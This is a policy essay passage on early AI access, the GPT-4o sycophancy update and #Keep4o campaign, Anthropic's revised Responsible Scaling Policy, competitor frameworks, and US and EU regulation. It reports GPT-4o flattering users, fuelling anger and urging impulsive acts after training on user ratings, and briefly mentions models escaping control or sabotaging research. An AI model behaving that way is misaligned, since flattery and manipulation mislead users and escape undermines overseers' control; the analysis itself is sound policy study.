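Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The company's page on the scheme, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Amazon's cloud business offered the model only to organisations on an approved list, giving priority to companies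 critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

The argument for giving defenders early access is strong. A flaw in a bank's software exists whether or not anyone has found it, and attackers with a comparable model can find it too. Defenders who get the model first can make repairs before attackers have one. The scheme produced results quickly. By early June, its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

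By the same argument, those left out had good reason to complain. Politico contacted eight cybersecurity agencies in continental Europe, and Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party* describes their frustration that American companies and the US and UK governments got access first. The Decoder reported that Germany's agency had talked with Anthropic but could not test the model, which Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested.

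Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access to the model. According to The Next Web, they had learned that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used every day, but no European institution could see the findings. The European Commission planned to send officials to San Francisco to ask for access, although US officials had blocked wider distribution on security grounds, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*.

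A competitor, OpenAI, took advantage of the dispute. It offered the Commission access to its own new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to make sure Europe's institutions and utilities were "properly defended".

The campaign for access succeeded, at least for a while. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) revealed that Anthropic had told the Commission at the start of June that it would give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Anthropic also invited about 150 more organisations. A week later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged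 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. The directive, an export order of 12 June, soon reversed some of the gains. ENISA lost its access, while Cisco and the security company Dragos kept theirs, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

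The excluded Europeans wanted a place on Anthropic's list, a much smaller request than a public release. Their argument resembles the case for parallel track, the early-access scheme for AIDS drugs. It supports priority for people with a special need but does not by itself justify selling the product to everyone. However, the programme for the AIDS drug ddI had a published rule about who qualified. Anthropic chose its own partners, and a European bank with the same flaws as JPMorganChase had no rule to appeal to.

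### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

At OpenAI, user approval first helped a flawed update get through testing and later led the company to bring back a model it had removed.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

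The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests checked specifically for sycophancy, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these few impressions against the good results. It launched the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

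OpenAI saw the problem by Sunday, two days after it finished the rollout. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good.

OpenAI had used user approval as a surrogate endpoint. It could quickly measure whether people liked the answers, but not whether the answers were good for them. The surrogate failed much as the one for the heart-rhythm drugs had, because users' ratings stayed high while the model's behavior got worse.

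On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on social media under the hashtag #Keep4o. Their complaints also filled an online question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Within days the company gave in and restored the model for paying customers. According to VentureBeat, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

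Attachment was only one reason users protested the removal of GPT-4o. Some spoke of it as a friend, and one student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study of 1,482 posts, found that about 27 percent expressed attachment and 13 percent described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, with some expressing both. One user called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to having no choice: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

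The best argument for these users is that they have evidence OpenAI lacks. Someone who has spent a year learning to get good work out of a model knows whether its replacement does the job, which general benchmarks may not show. That person also has to adapt to the new model. However, the posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, so they are a better guide to what the campaigners cared about than to what ChatGPT users in general wanted.

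OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to OpenAI's retirement notice (2026). The company also said it had made newer models warmer in response to the campaign. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had started building their own versions of the model before it disappeared.

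The protest continued after the retirement. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. In October 2026, a campaigner asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could run it themselves. QbitAI's *Eight Months After Its Removal, the Campaign to Save GPT-4o Continues* (2026, in Chinese) summarises his complaint that OpenAI considers the model too outdated to keep but too valuable to give away.

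### How far users resemble patients

The unmet-need argument assumed that patients faced a dire outcome without the drug, that the risk fell on patients who had consented to it, and that a later trial would expose a bad drug. Some of these conditions hold for AI users, but which ones depends on what the users are asking for.

People dying of diseases that AI might help cure face the same outcome as the AIDS patients did, but they are further from a treatment. An AIDS patient in 1989 wanted ddI, a particular drug with some evidence behind it, and would have taken it the same week. A cancer patient today who wants faster AI progress is hoping that a future model will lead to a treatment and that the treatment will pass its trials in time. Any one model release is unlikely to save that patient.

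Network defenders also face a serious threat, but AI developers helped to create it, whereas HIV would have killed people whether or not Bristol-Myers developed ddI. Defenders need a head start largely because companies are building models that attackers will eventually use, so the urgency is partly a reason to build such models more slowly.

For most users of GPT-4o, losing it meant disappointment or extra work, and they had other models to turn to. But some had used it for emotional support, and an abrupt removal may have harmed them. This is a reason to give users notice and help with the change, which is roughly what OpenAI said it had done when it retired the model.

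The comparison with patients is weakest on who bears the risk. A patient who takes an unproven drug mostly endangers himself. If superintelligence fails in the way Bostrom imagines, it kills everyone, including people who would rather have waited. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. But his calculation averages over all of them, so it could favor a launch that nobody would call a success. If a launch were certain to kill 19 in every 20 people and give the survivors 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 70.

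Bostrom does not claim that his results settle what governments should do. He deliberately leaves out the interests of future generations, and notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be justified if they made human extinction less likely. Even so, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wrote an angry reply to the paper, whose support for faster AI he considers abhorrent. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Unlike a patient who agrees to surgery, he does not consent to the risk.

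The risks of GPT-4o fell mostly on its users, who are the closest equivalent to patients in this respect, but some of the people exposed had not weighed those risks. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

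Consent is also hard to establish for GPT-4o. Users could not have agreed to the April 2025 update, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and so did not announce it in advance. A sycophantic model may also affect the judgment of the people whose consent matters. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, mentions one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. Their opposition would then be weak evidence that the model was good for them. This does not justify ignoring everyone who liked GPT-4o, and it hardly applies to someone who complains that the new model writes worse copy. The security teams in Project Glasswing gave much better consent, because they were experts, knew what the model could do and had asked for it.

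The promise to correct problems later is most credible when access is limited. Anthropic could cut off a partner that misused Mythos Preview, and ENISA learned how quickly access can end. But the extinction in Bostrom's model would be irreversible, so he puts the testing before full deployment.

GPT-4o became harder to correct as people grew used to it. OpenAI reversed the April update within days, before anyone relied on it. When it removed GPT-4o itself in August, people had been using the model for 15 months, and the protest kept it in ChatGPT for another six. OpenAI presented the removal as a product upgrade, not a safety recall, but a recall would have faced the same attachment. If OpenAI published the weights, as the campaigner asked, it could no longer recall the model at all.

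## The case that a cautious developer only hands the lead to others

A developer that can withstand its users' impatience still has competitors. If it holds a model back for another month of tests, a less careful company may release a similar one first, and the public will face the danger anyway. Several AI companies give this as a reason for not promising on their own to meet a fixed safety standard.

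Anthropic makes the argument most fully in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer's models, so no single company can keep it low. If one company pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research, and its caution could leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

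Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

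Even if rivals would continue, the argument works only if the risk from them would rise by more than the careful company removes by stopping. Suppose a careful company's model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rivals' models together have a 4 percent chance. If the careful company stops, its 1 percent disappears, so the world becomes less safe only if the rivals' risk rises by more than a quarter, from 4 percent to above 5.

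Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) why he expects a pause by one company to backfire. Some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity and probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. The company that paused would look "deluded and over-alarmist" to politicians who had seen no proof of danger. Karnofsky also thinks a proposal that everyone slow down is most credible when it comes from the leader, so a company that wants this should stay in front.

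Whether a pause hands the lead to others depends much on how long it lasts. Karnofsky was thinking of safeguards against the best-funded state hackers, which he believes could take years of paused development to build. Rivals could overtake a company in that time. A company is much less likely to lose its lead through a delay of some weeks, which Anthropic chose in November 2026 when it put off training its next model.

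### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its policy around AI Safety Levels, which were loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required protections against theft before Anthropic trained a model and protections against misuse before it released one.

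Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months. It designed the tests to warn it before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the next level's protections against theft were not ready, Anthropic would stop training it. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

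Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do with tools such as search engines and textbooks. It might relax its safeguards if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find. But it said in a footnote that it would not count information available from other companies' language models, because the fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It cited the danger of a race to the bottom.

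The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments.

METR had suggested a wider exception in its original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop. A developer could continue if its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, including lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

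Anthropic adopted something closer to this in October 2024, in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that this version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. Well before 2026, therefore, the company could cite its rivals as a reason to lower its safeguards. Yet version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

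### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep the level 3 safeguards it already has. Protection against theft by state-level hackers, which Anthropic had planned to require at a higher level, is now a recommendation to the industry.

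Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements that it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker requirements, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic may now justify a release partly on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what rivals' models already pose. If it does so when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain what part the comparison played in the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the risk assessment. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is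 significant, even if the added risk is small.

Appendix A of the policy covers three situations involving competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
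| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in the situation Kaplan described, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. One careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second promise, however careful the others are. That promise also doesn't apply if Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, so uncertainty about them counts in favour of going ahead.

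The first two promises also depend on what "highly capable" means. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic has since redefined the term twice. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic specifies that it would not count as a doubling if AI did much of the research but progress held steady because other sources of improvement were declining.

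The other 2026 revisions mostly concern oversight:

- Version 3.1, in April, stated that Anthropic remained free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic described this as a clarification.
- Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a risk assessment and to approve the reviewers.
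- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons. It now concerns whether a model can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would need.
- Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. It also reduced the number of employees who must see the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

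None of them restored the commitment to pause.

### Rivals in other companies' frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

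The duty to announce the change is useful because outsiders would at least learn that the standard had fallen. The other conditions are weaker than they look. Once an unguarded model is on the market, a developer can easily conclude that a second one would add little risk. And a promise to be safer than a rival requires less whenever the rival becomes more careless.

In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. It warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

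Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger. Its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, assigned a model the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which a model offering the same help as an existing product would not do. A company with this kind of definition needs no special clause about rivals and has no lowered safeguard to announce, because such a model never reaches the threshold.

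### How small additions make a large risk

A company can move from an absolute safety standard to a comparative one without deciding to accept more danger. It first sets a limit on the total risk it will tolerate. A rival then exceeds that limit, so the company can no longer keep total risk below it by refusing to release its own model. The company then considers only how much risk its model would add, finds that the amount is small, and releases the model. When the next company makes the same calculation, its baseline includes the risk from that model.

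Suppose that existing AI models pose a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, and that companies A, B and C had all once agreed that 2 percent was the most anyone should accept. They now follow a different rule, under which a company may release any model that adds no more than half a percentage point. Each releases one model every six months, and older models stay in use. For simplicity, the risks add up:

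| Round | After A's release | After B's release | After C's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

The original limit would have stopped C's first release. Under the new rule, all twelve go ahead and the total reaches 7 percent within two years.

The outcome is worse if the companies define "small" as a proportion of the existing risk. If each release may increase the total risk by a quarter, A's first model can add only a quarter of a percentage point. But twelve such increases bring the total to about 14.6 percent, and the last release alone adds 2.9 points, more than the entire original limit.

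Non-inferiority trials can drift in a similar way, a problem statisticians call biocreep. After several generations of drugs, each slightly worse than the last, the newest may be hardly better than a placebo.

The companies' argument is strongest when risks do not add up like this. Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one unguarded model. Suppose the yearly risk is 3 percent if at least one such model is available and zero if none is. The first company to release one adds 3 percentage points and the next two add nothing, so those two could fairly say that holding back would protect nobody.

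But the first company can soon make the same argument. Once all three models are available, withdrawing any one of them would not reduce the risk, so each company's marginal risk is zero. The three together still impose a 3 percent risk, which the companies could remove by withdrawing all of them. Comparing each company with its rivals can't show which one should act, and it gives them all the same reason not to withdraw.

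The companies' argument is weaker for accidents. Whether a model escapes its developers' control depends on how that company built and guarded it, and one company taking this risk does not reduce the risk at another. The risks add up, so a careful company that stops lowers the total risk by its own share, unless its absence makes the others more dangerous. Much of Anthropic's policy concerns risks of this kind, including sabotage by AI models that a company uses in its own research.

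### Nobody can see the rival's safeguards

A company that justifies releasing a model by comparing it with competitors' models has to know how dangerous those models are. Karnofsky admits that this is very hard. Anthropic knows little about its competitors' safeguards and only part of what their models can do, especially models still in training or used only internally.

He gives this as a reason not to make stricter promises. If Anthropic had to pause whenever it lacked proof that competitors were taking some precaution, it might have to stop and lose a great deal when nobody thought stopping was wise. This worry is reasonable, but the same ignorance undermines the marginal-risk argument, because a company that doesn't know what precautions its rivals take can't know that they are careless.

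The problem is smallest when a rival publishes its model's weights, since anyone can then test the model and try to remove its safeguards. Outsiders can also probe a model sold as an online service. But they can't see how well a competitor guards its weights against theft, or what its unreleased models do inside the company.

Without such evidence, each company can cite the others. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's policy each allow the company to respond to a lapse at the other, and neither company has to show that it would have met the higher standard if the other had. Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

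Karnofsky replies that there was little to lose, because he doesn't believe such a policy would make any leading AI company slow down significantly, whatever the company had written. If he is right, governments should know that they can't leave safety to the companies. This is a respectable defence of candour, though it means that the earlier promises protected the public less than they seemed to.

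He also rejects the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race but neither trusts the other. He thinks some companies just behind the leaders would welcome the chance to race. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if all of them are careful may never take effect unless a law forces the unwilling ones to comply. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be pushing harder for such a law.

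Some people inside the companies want coordination. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI developers signed a call for the ability to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the call.

### The argument over the broken promise

Critics of version 3.0 objected more to the timing than to the reasoning. A company learns how much it would lose by pausing only when it is close to having to pause, and a promise it can withdraw at that point offers little protection.

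Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects evidence that people inside and outside Anthropic had taken the promise seriously. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. When one critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Anthropic itself wrote in its 2023 announcement that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if safeguards fall behind.

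Anthropic's defenders point out that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily read it as a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He regards the first version as a draft that people wrongly came to treat as sacred, and asks them to judge each change on its merits.

Some of the critics nearly agree with him about the merits. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still face consequences for breaking its word. This seems fair. Other companies and governments have to decide how far to rely on Anthropic's next promise, and the fact that it broke the last one is relevant even if the change was wise.

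Mowshowitz adds that the new policy goes further than the October 2024 clause, which applied only when another developer had reached a danger threshold or was about to. Anthropic can now be the first to cross one without the full safeguards. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic arguably the leader already, which makes "others would set the pace" an awkward excuse. But under the appendix, a lead counts only when there is clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon, and a few months' advantage may not qualify.

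Before the promise failed, Anthropic had kept it at least once when doing so was difficult. In May 2025 the company could no longer rule out that its models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so it put the level 3 safeguards in place. Karnofsky describes the work this took across the company, from building filters into its products to handling complaints from customers whose legitimate requests had been blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something like the policy.

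However, Anthropic loosened the level 3 security standard that same month to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that a few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. Anthropic thus kept its promise, with some adjustment, while the burden was moderate, and withdrew it before the burden became large.

### Ambiguous tests and published risk reports

Anthropic's other defence is that the old thresholds did not work. In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), it describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available.

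The company had expected that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, it had to take precautions alone while everyone else remained unconvinced. Karnofsky expects a long period in which developers can't show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either.

The ambiguity of the evidence explains why the thresholds failed to persuade others, but it is a weaker reason for Anthropic to relax its own standard. The FDA would refuse a drug on evidence this ambiguous. Karnofsky describes Anthropic's recommendations for the industry as "FDA-inspired" because developers would have to make the case that their risks were low. Anthropic wants a regulator to apply that standard to every developer, but until then it won't commit to meeting the standard unconditionally.

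Karnofsky has a better argument about incentives. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have to stop work for years if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

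On 10 February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on judgments "more subjective than we would like".

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. They cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and must explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but it doesn't have to delay a model if it misses them. A company is more likely to admit a danger when doing so won't force a delay.

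Williams and Freund came to this view after a negative first reaction. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer more information. They prefer the third and note that no other leading developer explains its decisions in such a structured way.

They also identify the main weakness. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted, or, since April, when the trust asks for one. A report that admits an unacceptable risk but defends the release would alarm people less than a pause would. Removing the penalty may make the reports more honest, but it also means Anthropic doesn't have to act when the findings are bad.

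### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive believes that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, shows that it is workable, and so puts pressure on others to copy it. He insists that the term does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

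Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

The history of safety frameworks partly supports him. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks. Anthropic can't show how much of this would have happened anyway, but others plainly borrowed from its policy.

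Karnofsky has become less confident that companies will compete over the wording of their policies. He now hopes they will compete over what they actually do, for example by trying to match the quality of each other's risk reports.

Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Critics think the acceleration has outweighed the influence. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. When it pushed the frontier anyway, they offered the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason to trust the company. Mowshowitz expects the new policy to make other companies less willing to bear costs for safety, because one of the most safety-minded developers has now endorsed the logic of the race.

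Both effects can be real, because they apply to different safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about weapons uses some computing power and annoys some customers, but a company can add it without falling behind, and may gain recruits by doing so. Waiting a year for better security brings no such benefit if rivals use the year to catch up. Anthropic's promises reflect this difference. The company will try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but "will not necessarily delay" a model to do it.

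## The case that national security cannot wait for full evidence

A company that fears careless rivals can ask for a law that binds all of them, but no American law can make a Chinese developer test its models. If the United States spends a year collecting evidence and China does not, China may be the first to build AI powerful enough to decide wars or dominate the world economy.

People who argue this way may care about safety as much as anyone else. They think an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would itself be a safety disaster. It could use AI to control its citizens and coerce other countries, and it might be more careless than the Americans about losing control of the technology. Like a disease in patients waiting for a new drug, a rival government can do harm while testing continues.

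The calculation resembles the one for an unproven drug. Suppose a month of extra testing lowers the chance of a disaster caused by an American model by one percentage point, but raises the chance that the rival gets ahead by *q* points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the extra month is worthwhile only if *q* is below 1. If the disaster would be five times as bad as losing the lead, *q* must be below 5. Someone can therefore accept every warning about AI accidents and still want faster releases, provided they think delay makes the rival much more likely to get ahead.

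### The race in American policy

The argument appears throughout the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). President Trump calls it "a national security imperative" for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan compares the contest to the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Its first recommendations, on "red tape", are that agencies repeal rules that hinder AI and consider a state's AI laws before giving that state money.

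The plan does include some testing. The White House concedes that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood", which makes them hard to use where lives are at stake, and recommends research on the problem. It also asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, went further in a strategy memorandum to his department's senior leaders on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He told them that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment".

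In AI research, alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the word and uses it among remarks on learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant agreement among the department's own offices. He gives no evidence for the comparison with either meaning.

His instructions on testing are clearer. He wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said such barriers were "now treated as operational risks".

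Hegseth offers field experience in place of long tests. Troops will try the models, and the department will gather their feedback "within days not years". This would catch frequent failures, and an army at war may reasonably accept some failures that a hospital would not. But a few weeks of ordinary use can't reveal a rare failure, or show how a model behaves when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

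### The attempt to override state laws

Several American states have passed AI laws, and the administration sees many of them as a handicap in the race. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

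Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor an agency has the power to cancel a state law.

The pressure may have worked without that power. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and the state rewrote it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado may have had other reasons for the rewrite. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Governor Jared Polis, who signed the original act in 2024, already supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws by the summer of 2025.

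Only Congress could settle the matter, and the leading bill has changed during the year. A draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum and letting stricter state laws stand, so that a national standard could only raise the level of evidence required.

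### Europe's postponement

The European Union has also given developers more time, but its reasons were mostly economic. The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI, which includes AI used in areas such as hiring, education, policing and credit, to show that it meets the law's requirements. In June, EU lawmakers postponed the start of that duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July.

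In the Council of the EU's statement on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister speaking for the member states called the change a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The Council traces the package to two reports on Europe's economy, including Mario Draghi's on competitiveness.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, attributes the delay mainly to unfinished technical standards, which left companies with no agreed way to show that they complied. That is a fair reason for a delay, but it means that until late 2027 companies can keep selling applicant-screening AI without the proof that the law was meant to require.

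The postponement did not weaken the requirements for frontier models. The duties on general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, as scheduled. The same regulation bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

### The turn of 2026

In May 2026 the American government's CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after public release, and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes this as a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails to beat China. National security was the reason for both policies. Officials now wanted to know what the models could do before they were released.

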